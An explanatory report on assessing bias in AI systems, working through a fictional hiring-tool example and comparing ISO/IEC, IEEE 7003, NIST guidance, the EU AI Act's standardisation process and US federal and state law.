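# How organisations assess bias in AI systems: standards, draft frameworks and the limits of measurement

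## What a bias assessment is

A bias assessment examines whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats some people, groups or objects systematically differently from others, and whether those differences do harm. Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies assess systems that rank job applicants, score loan applications or pick out patients for extra care, or hire specialists to do so. The work starts before any testing, with decisions about what the system is for and whom it could hurt. It then involves checking the data and comparing results between groups, and it continues for as long as the system is in use. Standards bodies and governments have written a good deal of guidance, mostly about which steps to take and which records to keep, and much less about how large a difference is acceptable.

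A fictional employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so it uses a screening tool that scores each application and advances the higher-scoring applicants to a recruiter for review. The employer wants to know whether the tool is biased, and the answer depends on which of several meanings of "biased" it uses.

### Bias, wanted and unwanted

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". It was published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issue computing standards jointly. The definition is neutral, whereas calling someone "biased" in ordinary speech is an accusation. Treatment covers any kind of action, including perceiving or representing someone, making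 a prediction, or making a decision. The difference must be systematic, so a recruiter who marks down every foreign diploma is biased, but one who misreads a single diploma has only made a mistake.

By this definition the employer's tool has to be biased, since its job is to treat strong applications differently from weak ones. ISO/IEC note that any classifier that treated all subgroups equally would have to give every case the same label. IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives the example of a search engine, which favours results that match the query. The IEEE working group calls this kind of bias productive, and wants developers to optimise it while they reduce the harmful kind.

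Unwanted bias is bias that harms people or defeats the purpose of the system. ISO/IEC describe a résumé-screening algorithm that favours years of continuous service. Its designers may have meant only to reward reliability, but it puts carers returning to work at a disadvantage and can also mark down casual workers with many short contracts. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) uses the term "at-risk group" for any subset of the people concerned whom unwanted bias can harm, such as the carers in this example. A group can be at risk whether or not the law protects it, and it can be an overlap between other groups, such as older women.

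The same difference can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Age profiling may be unacceptable in a job application and essential in choosing a medical treatment. ISO/IEC also describe a self-driving car that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, an error that has no effect because the car avoids both equally well.

Statisticians use "bias" for a consistent offset between an estimate and the true value, as when a scale always reads a kilogram heavy. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. If the screening tool scored every applicant five points too low, its scores would have a statistical bias, but the ranking would stay the same and no group would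 be disadvantaged. If it scored only older applicants five points too low, it would be biased in both senses. ISO/IEC warn that reducing a bias inherited from society can increase statistical bias. They give a hiring system that deliberately favours one gender, to make up for that gender's past underrepresentation in a profession, as an example of a positive effect, though the law may not allow an employer to do this.

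ISO/IEC decline to define fairness because ideas of what is fair vary with culture, generation, place and political opinion. They instead list common ways in which people find AI systems unfair. A system can withhold opportunities or resources, work less well for some people than for others, reinforce stereotypes, demean people, or represent some groups too much, too little or not at all. Two of their examples show why an assessor cannot determine whether a system is fair just by measuring its bias. A university that hires people with relevant qualifications far out of proportion to their share of the population is biased, but most people would call this fair, provided that its idea of "relevant" does not itself discriminate. If the university rejected every candidate, it would have no bias, but the qualified candidates would have good reason to call that unfair.

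### Discrimination in law

Unlawful discrimination is a legal category defined in terms of protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Schwartz and colleagues describe two forms that US courts generally recognise. The first, direct discrimination (called disparate treatment in the US), is a decision that treats a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. An employer that set its tool to subtract points from women's applications would be discriminating directly.

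Disparate impact, which is similar to indirect discrimination in European law, arises when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group with a protected characteristic. A preference for applicants with no gaps in employment could have that effect on women if women in the applicant pool have taken more career breaks than men.

Neither legal form matches the ISO and IEC definition of bias. A tool can systematically harm casual workers without breaking any discrimination law, because contract history is seldom a protected characteristic. Conversely, a manager who rejects one applicant because of race has discriminated even if nobody can find a pattern.

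Group comparisons are especially ill-suited to assessing disability bias. Schwartz and colleagues explain that claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", in which a person does poorly on an assessment because of a disability and loses a job opportunity as a result. The Act can also require an employer to change its process for one applicant. A tool could advance disabled and non-disabled applicants at identical rates and still wrongly screen out someone whose speech impairment caused errors in an automated interview. Equal rates also do not show whether that applicant received the adjustment the law required.

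### What the employer's figures show

Suppose the employer counts its results. Of 600 applicants in group A, the tool advances 300. Of 400 in group B, it advances 136. The share of a group that receives the favourable outcome is its selection rate, here 300/600 = 50% for group A and 136/400 = 34% for group B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

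34% ÷ 50% = 0.68

An applicant in group B was about two-thirds as likely to advance as one in group A. If the tool had advanced both groups at group A's rate, 200 applicants in group B would have gone through, 64 more than did. Luck is a poor explanation, because if both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap this wide between groups of this size would occur less than once in a million such rounds. The ratio is also below four-fifths, which counts as evidence of adverse impact under US federal guidelines on employee selection. The tool therefore treated the two groups systematically differently, and the employer has a reason to investigate.

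It does not yet know the cause. Suppose the 1,000 people had applied for two different jobs, one with many openings and one with few:

| | Group A: applied | Group A: advanced | Group B: applied | Group B: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job with many openings | 450 | 270 (60%) | 140 | 84 (60%) |
| Job with few openings | 150 | 30 (20%) | 260 | 52 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 136 (34%) |

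Within each job the impact ratio is exactly 1, so the whole gap comes from which job people applied for. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split. The employer would still have to ask why group B applied mostly for the job that was harder to get, and whether its own advertising had steered them there.

The totals also don't record who was qualified, so the employer cannot use them to compare error rates, such as how often the tool rejected qualified people in each group. They don't explain any single rejection, and they leave out everyone who never applied. Schwartz and colleagues describe a case in which advertisements for technical jobs were meant for women but reached mostly men, because the software that placed them was minimising cost. A selection rate calculated from the applications would not reveal that.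 A ratio of 1 would not prove good treatment either, because the tool could choose carefully among group A, pick names at random from group B, and advance half of each.

### Where unwanted bias comes from

To explain a gap, the employer has to look for its sources, which Schwartz and colleagues sort into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups and disadvantage others, often without prejudice, because most people simply follow the existing rules. One of their examples is everyday infrastructure built without disabled people in mind. Computational and statistical bias comes from errors in data and modelling. NIST's news release about the report mentions software trained on data that underrepresents a gender or ethnic group. Human-cognitive bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to interpret information and fill in what is missing,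 as when the authorities suspect someone of a crime partly because of the person's neighbourhood.

All three could easily arise with the screening tool. Perhaps the employer used to recruit people its staff knew, most of whom belonged to group A. The tool's training data would then contain few successful employees from group B, leaving little evidence for scoring new applicants from that group. Recruiters might then trust a low score even when the application contradicted it, a habit known as automation bias.

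An organisation that examined only its data would miss some of the bias. Schwartz and colleagues held that statistical methods for repairing datasets are necessary but not sufficient. A dataset can represent the population accurately and thereby record past discrimination. Deleting the protected characteristic does not help much, because a model can infer it from other variables, known as proxies. It can infer race from a postal code, for example, or gender from browsing history. Developers can also introduce bias through what they choose to measure. In one case the report cites, developers used past medical costs to predict who would need care. Groups with poor access to health care, including African Americans, had lower costs than their illnesses warranted, so the predictions badly understated their needs. Counting the patients of each race in the data would not have exposed the problem.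 Other sources of bias lie outside the data, in the decision to use AI at all, in its use for tasks it was not designed for, and in what people do with its output.

NIST had shifted towards this view under criticism. Its draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), already discussed social factors. But the *Comment of 20 Organizations In Response To NIST SP 1270* (2021) objected that the draft concentrated on narrow technical definitions, and argued that technical causes account for only a small fraction of the harm. According to NIST, Reva Schwartz named the new emphasis on societal context as the main change in the final version. Schwartz also called such approaches an emerging area where people still had to work out how to measure things.

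The data still matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon et al., 2025) calls data biases key drivers of algorithmic discrimination, and adds that researchers have studied their relative importance and interaction too little. Part of the disagreement is over how much to count as "data". A check on who is in the dataset would have missed the medical-cost error, but a reviewer who asked what the cost column stood in for would have had a fair chance of finding it.

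### Laws, standards and other documents

An employer looking for instructions will find documents that differ greatly in authority, some with similar titles. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it. A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved through a formal procedure, and it is not binding on its own. For example, IEEE (2025) lists IEEE 7003 as an active standard, published in January 2025 and available free of charge.

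ISO and IEC also publish two lesser types of document. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it covers a subject that is still developing or one where members are not ready to agree on a full standard. A technical report contains information and no requirements. The 2021 ISO/IEC document on bias is a technical report, and it remained one when the European standards bodies adopted it in 2023.

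A draft standard is a text that members are still commenting or voting on, so its wording can change. The final draft on treating unwanted bias was open for voting from June to September 2024, and ISO/IEC (2024) published it as a technical specification that year. Drafts are still worth reading, because organisations can see early what a regulation may later refer to.

A voluntary framework is guidance that an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. The best known in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other things, from the framework. Schwartz and colleagues state that their 2022 NIST report on bias, which is also voluntary guidance, creates no legal requirement or legal defence.

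In standards and specifications, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2004) describe as a course of action that is preferred but not necessarily required. In the final draft on unwanted bias, a "shall" clause requires an organisation to identify the people with a stake in the system throughout development. The "should" clause that follows recommends considering anyone whom unwanted bias could foreseeably affect, not only the system's users. An organisation can truthfully claim to follow the document without acting on the recommendation, provided it meets the requirement. Even a requirement binds only organisations that choose to follow the document or are obliged to by law or contract.

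A claim of conformance is an organisation's own statement that it has met all the requirements of a document. Certification means that an independent body has checked this and confirmed it in writing. A technical report has no requirements, so a supplier that advertises conformance with one is claiming very little. IEEE (2024) describes the processes in IEEE 7003 as "certification-oriented", which means that they suit an outside audit, not that any user of the standard has passed one. IEEE also has certification criteria for algorithmic bias, called CertifAIEd (The Fast Mode, *Using Bias Intentionally in Artificial Intelligence*).

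A buyer should also ask what the certificate covers. Many of these documents are process standards, which set out the steps to take and record but not what result is good enough. The fictional employer could complete every required step, record an impact ratio of 0.68 and its reasons for accepting it, and still conform.

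## Finding out which laws and standards apply

An organisation first has to find out which documents on bias bind it. That depends on where it operates, what it uses the system for and its role. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If the fictional employer bought its screening tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. European Union (EU) law then places most of the duties on the software company.

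None of the seven documents in the table below is binding on its own. Three of them appear in this report for the first time. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI, and it covers far more than bias. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are jointly drafting prEN 18283 to support the EU's AI Act ("pr" marks a draft). ISO and IEC have begun work on TS 26312, a specification for healthcare organisations.

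| Document | Publisher and date | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | IEEE, January 2025 | Active standard | Algorithmic bias throughout a system's life | Voluntary; contains requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | ISO and IEC, 2021; European edition 2023 | Published technical report | Measuring and treating bias at every stage | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | ISO and IEC, October 2024; European edition November 2024 | Published technical specification | Unwanted bias in machine learning that sorts cases into classes or predicts numbers | Voluntary; contains requirements |
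| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC, 2023 | Published standard | How an organisation manages its AI | Voluntary; open to certification; no special standing under the AI Act |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | In use, under revision | AI risks in general, including harmful bias | Voluntary |
| prEN 18283 | CEN and CENELEC, draft of November 2026 | Draft standard | Assessing and treating bias, in support of the AI Act | None yet |
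| ISO/IEC TS 26312 | ISO and IEC, no publication date | Approved project with a working draft | Bias in AI that healthcare organisations buy, introduce and monitor | None yet |

A European edition of an international document may have no legal effect in the EU, though it is easily mistaken for a standard that does. The Estonian catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report lists no directive or regulation that the report supports. The European edition of the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias is still a technical specification.

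The healthcare project is the youngest of the seven. It entered the catalogue in December 2025 as an ISO/IEC proposal, *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations*. Members have since approved the work as *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare*, and a working group has prepared a draft. It is meant for hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and similar bodies, and for those who regulate their use of AI. It covers buying, introducing and monitoring systems, including those that patients use directly, but leaves development to other standards. It also excludes the personal biases of the people who use a system, such as automation bias, so a hospital that followed it would need another way to check whether its doctors trust a risk score too readily.

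### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Three of its provisions deal directly with bias.

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine those datasets for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found. Neither provision sets a numerical limit, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. Article 4a lets organisations process sensitive personal data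 for this work under strict conditions.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. If the screening tool retrained itself each year on the people the employer had hired, and it gave group B low scores, few people from group B would reach a recruiter and few would be hired. The next year's training data would then seem to confirm the low scores. The provider of such a system must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain.

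These duties fall on providers, but deployers have some too. A deployer must use the system according to the instructions, monitor how it works and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it also takes on the provider's duties. So an employer that had the tool rebuilt around its own hiring records should check whether it now counts as a provider.

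The duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Discrimination law already applies, so an employer in the EU can face a claim now over what its tool does.

### How a standard gains legal effect

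A provider could try to satisfy Article 10 with its own methods and defend them if an authority asked. The Act offers an easier route through harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

The process starts when the Commission sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements it wants covered. CEN and CENELEC draft the standard in a joint committee called JTC 21, whose experts join through their national standards bodies. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where national members vote and anyone can comment. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

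Once it has done so, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a public authority then has the burden of proving that the system does not conform. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each harmonised standard to have an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and lists the relevant requirements it leaves out. The presumption does not settle claims under discrimination law, so a rejected applicant could still bring one against an employer whose tool met every harmonised standard.

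One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies with the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft fell short of the required approval when its enquiry closed in January 2026, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee set aside five days in March for the disputed ones. By the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard.

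The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the AI Act's quality management requirement and ruled it unsuitable. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the international standard uses a different concept of "risk" from the Act and has a different overall aim. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it as a European standard anyway, but ETUC notes that nobody intends it to become a harmonised one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not prove that a supplier complies with the Act, though it may be good evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI.

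### The draft European standard on bias

prEN 18283 is the standard that would matter most for a bias assessment in the EU. It originated in May 2023, before the Act was final, when the Commission requested standards on the quality of datasets. The request called for procedures to detect and address bias and "potential for proxy discrimination" (quoted in Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the bias project to November 2024.

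The work soon fell behind schedule. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. In June 2025 it replaced its original request with one that matched the final Act. Under the new request, the standards must cover every element of Article 10. CEN and CENELEC had barely ten weeks to meet the new deadline of 31 August 2025, and they missed it.

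CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the wider working groups commented. A standard that passed its public enquiry could also skip the final formal vote, and the committee would then hold any comments over for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A real flaw identified during a successful enquiry might remain in the published standard.

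Experts worked on the bias draft and its companion on dataset quality, prEN 18284, at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the bias draft as under development. The German catalogue now has an edition dated November 2026, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), available to order in English. National bodies normally issue a draft in this form so that people can comment on it during the enquiry.

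Timing could be tight. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its entry into force as a harmonised standard. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry closed at the end of February 2027 would take effect in mid-November, about two weeks before the duties for recruitment tools begin. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it. A provider that waits for the final text before examining its data takes a considerable risk, particularly because Article 10 will apply whether or not a standard exists.

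The public summary of the draft gives its scope but not its individual requirements. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the design of the algorithm. This is wider than Article 10, which concerns data. According to DIN, the scope also includes bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own "specification of the AI system", read in the light of the AI Act.

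Under that wording, if the company that made the screening tool had specified that it should reward unbroken employment, the company might argue that the resulting disadvantage to returning carers was not "unwanted" bias. The reference to the Act should prevent this where the result is discrimination that EU law prohibits, since no specification can override Article 10. It is less clear whether the reference would help casual workers, whom discrimination law seldom protects as a group. The ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias starts from the people a system could harm, and anyone commenting on the European draft might ask whether the draft's detailed clauses do the same.

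### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

This gives a committee of technical experts a good deal of influence over what fair treatment means in practice. Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act outsources difficult questions of value, including how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Standards bodies could answer these questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they could seek a consensus among groups with conflicting interests, though there may be none to find. Davis and Schmidt also argue that a standard loose enough to suit every use of AI may be too vague to help anyone, while a precise one may not suit the variety of systems and social values.

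This is harder to avoid because the Commission's reviewers use a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. Such tests work well for the strength of a cable. A bias test can show that an impact ratio is 0.68, but someone still has to decide whether 0.68 is acceptable for a particular job and its applicants. A committee could write a number into the standard, which would be a political choice, or tell providers to set and justify their own limit, which would leave the choice to the companies that the Act is supposed to regulate.

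*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that EU law treats harmonised standards as legal acts but intends them to remain technical and free of political judgement, which is difficult when they cover fundamental rights. Civil society groups object to who sets the standards. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the European standards bodies as dominated by industry and inaccessible to people without the money and time to take part.

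Supporters of the arrangement have practical reasons. Davis and Schmidt, despite their doubts, acknowledge that a general law can leave fast-changing detail to bodies that revise their texts more easily than a parliament amends a statute. Providers gain legal certainty, and international cooperation becomes simpler. They add that it is easier to criticise the decision to defer to standards bodies than to find solutions within the EU's chosen framework. A provider that has to examine its data by December 2027 will probably prefer an imperfect standard to the words "appropriate measures" alone.

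The Commission has also tried to bring in the missing expertise. The European Commission (2025), when asked about the risk of leaving fundamental rights to private bodies, conceded that the subject "might appear as a new challenge" in product safety law and pointed to the demands for inclusiveness and rights expertise in its request. The June 2025 version of the request obliges CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. In January 2026, they announced an agreement, initially for three years, under which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights joins the committee's discussions and submits contributions (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The agreement came rather late for the bias standard, since the experts in Delft were going through a full draft that same month.

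On industry dominance, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure comes from a spring 2025 survey answered by 146 of 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. In the extreme case that all 49 non-respondents came from industry, a bare majority of respondents would be only about 38% of the committee. Outsiders can't check the figure because the Commission holds no official statistics and the membership list doesn't give professional affiliations. Even an accurate count would show little about who has time to write the text. The Commission funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations to take part, but admits that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

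The Commission has limited control over the standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers and advisers to the committee, and it can refuse to cite a standard that fails to reflect the law, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's explanations but considered the issue of transparency unresolved, especially public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership.

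The funding and the agreement with the rights agency address the complaint about expertise better than the complaint about authority. An adviser can tell a committee what EU case law requires, but the committee has no better mandate than before to decide questions the case law doesn't settle.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so a bias assessment there matters mainly as evidence in disputes under discrimination law. The federal government has been withdrawing from one of the two halves of that law, disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, then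 moved to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had begun a similar change to its lending rules a month earlier.

In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. An American employer with an impact ratio of 0.68 is less likely to hear from a federal agency than it was in 2024, but applicants can still sue it under Title VII. Disparate treatment also remains unlawful, and the agencies still pursue it. An employer that responded to the ratio by adding points to group B's scores could face a disparate treatment claim.

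Several states have gone the other way. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a discrimination claim and the employer's defence. The quality, scope, recency and results of the testing all matter, as does the employer's response to the results. An employer that recorded 0.68 and did not investigate might have been better off in court without testing, although the lack of a test would also be relevant. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, regardless of intent. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

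Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, is narrower. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The law offers a defence to a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing. It also gives NIST's voluntary guidance some legal weight, because a defendant that substantially complies with the guidance can use the same defence for a violation it discovers through an internal review.

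Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have gone much further. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to complete impact assessments and run a risk management programme, for which the law named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as reference points. The legislature postponed the law, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, centres on disclosure.

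Critics of Colorado's 2024 law thought it vague and expensive, particularly for small companies that had bought a tool and knew little about how it worked. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. He objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and worried that differing state laws would hold back the industry. Opponents could also point out that Colorado already prohibited discrimination, whether or not AI was involved. Companies had little idea in advance how much testing would count as "reasonable care", and the standards mentioned in the law would not have given them a figure.

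Supporters of the 2024 law, including consumer and labour groups, argued that existing discrimination law works badly when nobody can see the discrimination. A rejected applicant cannot know that the tool advanced half of one group and a third of another. Only the provider and the deployer can make that comparison, and the 2024 law would have required them to look for such differences. Disclosure gives people something to act on and costs companies less, but it is most useful to someone who already suspects that something went wrong. A notice that an employer uses automated screening does not reveal selection rates. Under the replacement, a Colorado employer has less legal incentive to calculate them, though a claimant's lawyer may later do so from the employer's records.

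## Defining the system, the people affected and the acceptable limits

Once an organisation knows which documents apply to it, it has to write down what the system is for, whom it could harm and how large a difference between groups it will accept. It should do this before any testing, because an employer that sees an impact ratio of 0.68 before choosing its limit, for example, will be tempted to set the limit at 0.65.

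IEEE 7003 and the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias both cover these first steps, but IEEE 7003 applies to more kinds of system. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) described the draft as meant for automated decision systems with or without machine learning. The "P" marks an IEEE project that is not yet an approved standard, and Koene chaired the group writing this one. In the published standard, Clauses 4, 5, 6 and 8 cover the first steps, Clause 7 covers data, and Clause 9 includes measures and monitoring.

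### Purpose, values and setting

Clause 4 covers the business case, which is the organisation's reason for having the system. The fictional employer's reason is that its recruiters cannot read every application. That justifies a tool that picks out suitable people, but not one that predicts who will stay longest. An employer that had written its reason down would be more likely to notice if the software company offered the second kind of tool.

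The same clause covers sensitive attributes (characteristics such as age or disability that need particular care), accountability, a values statement and proposed boundaries of acceptability. The boundaries depend on the values statement. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for January describe a draft section that required organisations to recognise that an unbiased system is impossible, and to state their point of view clearly so that others would understand which bias they considered acceptable. The employer might write that it would rather interview some unsuitable people than overlook suitable ones from a group it has seldom hired. It would then need a limit on how many suitable people the tool may miss, and a limit on selection rates alone would not be enough.

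ISO/IEC's final draft requires an organisation to define and document the intended operating conditions under which it will evaluate the system for bias. For speech recognition, it could record that it expects both native and non-native speakers. The amount of detail should match the organisation's role. A company that sells a general model should anticipate many settings, while one that deploys a system should describe its own setting more precisely. The software company might list the languages and kinds of job its screening tool can handle, and the employer would name its two jobs and say who usually applies for them.

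IEEE 7003 has a close equivalent in its guidelines on application boundaries, the limits within which the developer has designed and validated a system. An organisation can cross such a boundary without changing the software. In January 2022, the working group discussed the possibility that using a system on a larger scale could amount to a new context of use. If the employer validated the tool for one office and then used it nationwide, the original description would no longer fit.

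A deployer often depends on its supplier for this information. The IEEE statement of purpose is addressed to organisations "creating" a system, and the employer did not create this one. ISO/IEC's final draft covers purchases directly. It requires producers to make available information on aspects of the system that can affect unwanted bias, subject to legal requirements, and to disclose and justify the extent of anything they withhold. It recommends, but does not require, that they supply the known limitations, the assumptions about use and the testing strategy, including the acceptance criteria. An employer that wants those would be wise to require them in the contract.

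Clause 5 of IEEE 7003 sets up the bias profile, a record that contains all of this and that every later step adds to. The IEEE P7003 Working Group describes the whole standard as centred on this profile. ISO/IEC's final draft also requires extensive documentation, but it spreads this across requirements, risks, data sources and test plans, and has no single record kept throughout the system's life.

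### The people who shape the system and the people it affects

Clause 6 distinguishes influencing stakeholders, who can shape the system, from impacted stakeholders, whom it affects. Some people are both, such as a recruiter who may help choose the tool's settings and whose own job then changes because of it. Listing the two groups side by side makes it easier to see who is affected but has no say. For the screening tool, these are the applicants, who could miss out on a job because of a low score. The software company and the head of recruitment have the most influence over the tool and little to lose from a low score.

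The 2018 paper mostly discussed harm to "users", but the published purpose refers to "stakeholders". "Stakeholders" fits the example better, since the users of a screening tool are recruiters, and an applicant may never learn that the tool exists.

ISO/IEC's final draft requires all organisations to identify stakeholders, but those that deploy or operate a system must also consider three groups: people about whom the system makes decisions, people who don't use it directly but receive information derived from it, and people whose data trained it. The employer must therefore consider both its applicants and the past candidates in the training data, even if those candidates applied years ago and have no further dealings with the company.

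The employer could think carefully about carers returning to work without consulting any of them. A note in the final draft explains that identifying stakeholders makes it possible to collect information from them about the bias they usually experience, but notes are not requirements. The employer must, however, document requirements for reducing unwanted bias. The draft suggests looking for these in the law, customers' expectations, company policy, records of earlier failures and databases of AI incidents, which might reveal a group the employer had not considered.

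In October 2022 the IEEE P7003 Working Group noted that its own draft did not yet deal with disability rights, a subject that affected many people and belonged in the section on stakeholders. More than four years earlier, Koene and his co-authors had given customers with visual impairments as an example of a subgroup that a developer might need to consider. By November 2022 material on disability had been written but not added to the draft. If specialists in bias can leave out disability for that long, an employer's project team can too, which is a good reason to show its list of stakeholders to outsiders.

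### Risks and signatures

Clause 8 requires a risk and impact assessment. It begins with the business case, where the employer can ask whether saving recruiters' time is worth the harm the tool could do. The assessment also contains two risk inventories. For the screening tool, the risks might include that a carer returning to work never gets an interview, or that the employer is sued.

The person whose position gives them control of the system has to sign the assessment, and the system's owner has to accept it. For example, the head of recruitment might sign it and the managing director might accept it. The duty belongs to the position, so it passes to the next head of recruitment if the present one leaves.

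It is less clear what a signature commits someone to. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) for July show members trying to separate "accountable", which they connected with internal governance, from "responsible", which they thought might carry liability. The signature establishes who inside the company answers for the assessment, but courts decide whether the company owes a rejected applicant compensation. A signed assessment is also not a certificate. In June 2022 the working group discussed presenting the standard as an aid to IEEE's separate certification, with no guarantee that an organisation following it would pass.

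Both signatories in the example work for the employer. ISO/IEC's final draft has no equivalent sign-off, but it requires organisations to declare which "diverse AI stakeholders" took part in the decision-making, and requires those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. These could include an outside group, such as a disability organisation that advised on the tool. But the clause attaches no consequence to the answer, so the employer can carry on using the tool even if a stakeholder is dissatisfied.

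The two documents agree on most of the steps:

| Step | IEEE 7003 | Required in ISO/IEC's final draft | Recommended in ISO/IEC's final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting | Business case and values statement (Clause 4) | Documented requirements for reducing unwanted bias; documented operating conditions | Detail in proportion to the organisation's role |
| People | Influencing and impacted stakeholders (Clause 6) | Stakeholder identification throughout development; extra groups for deployers | Considering everyone whom unwanted bias could foreseeably affect |
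| Risk | Risk and impact assessment, required (Clause 8) | Identifying, documenting, assessing and treating risks of unwanted bias | A risk management system such as ISO/IEC 23894 |
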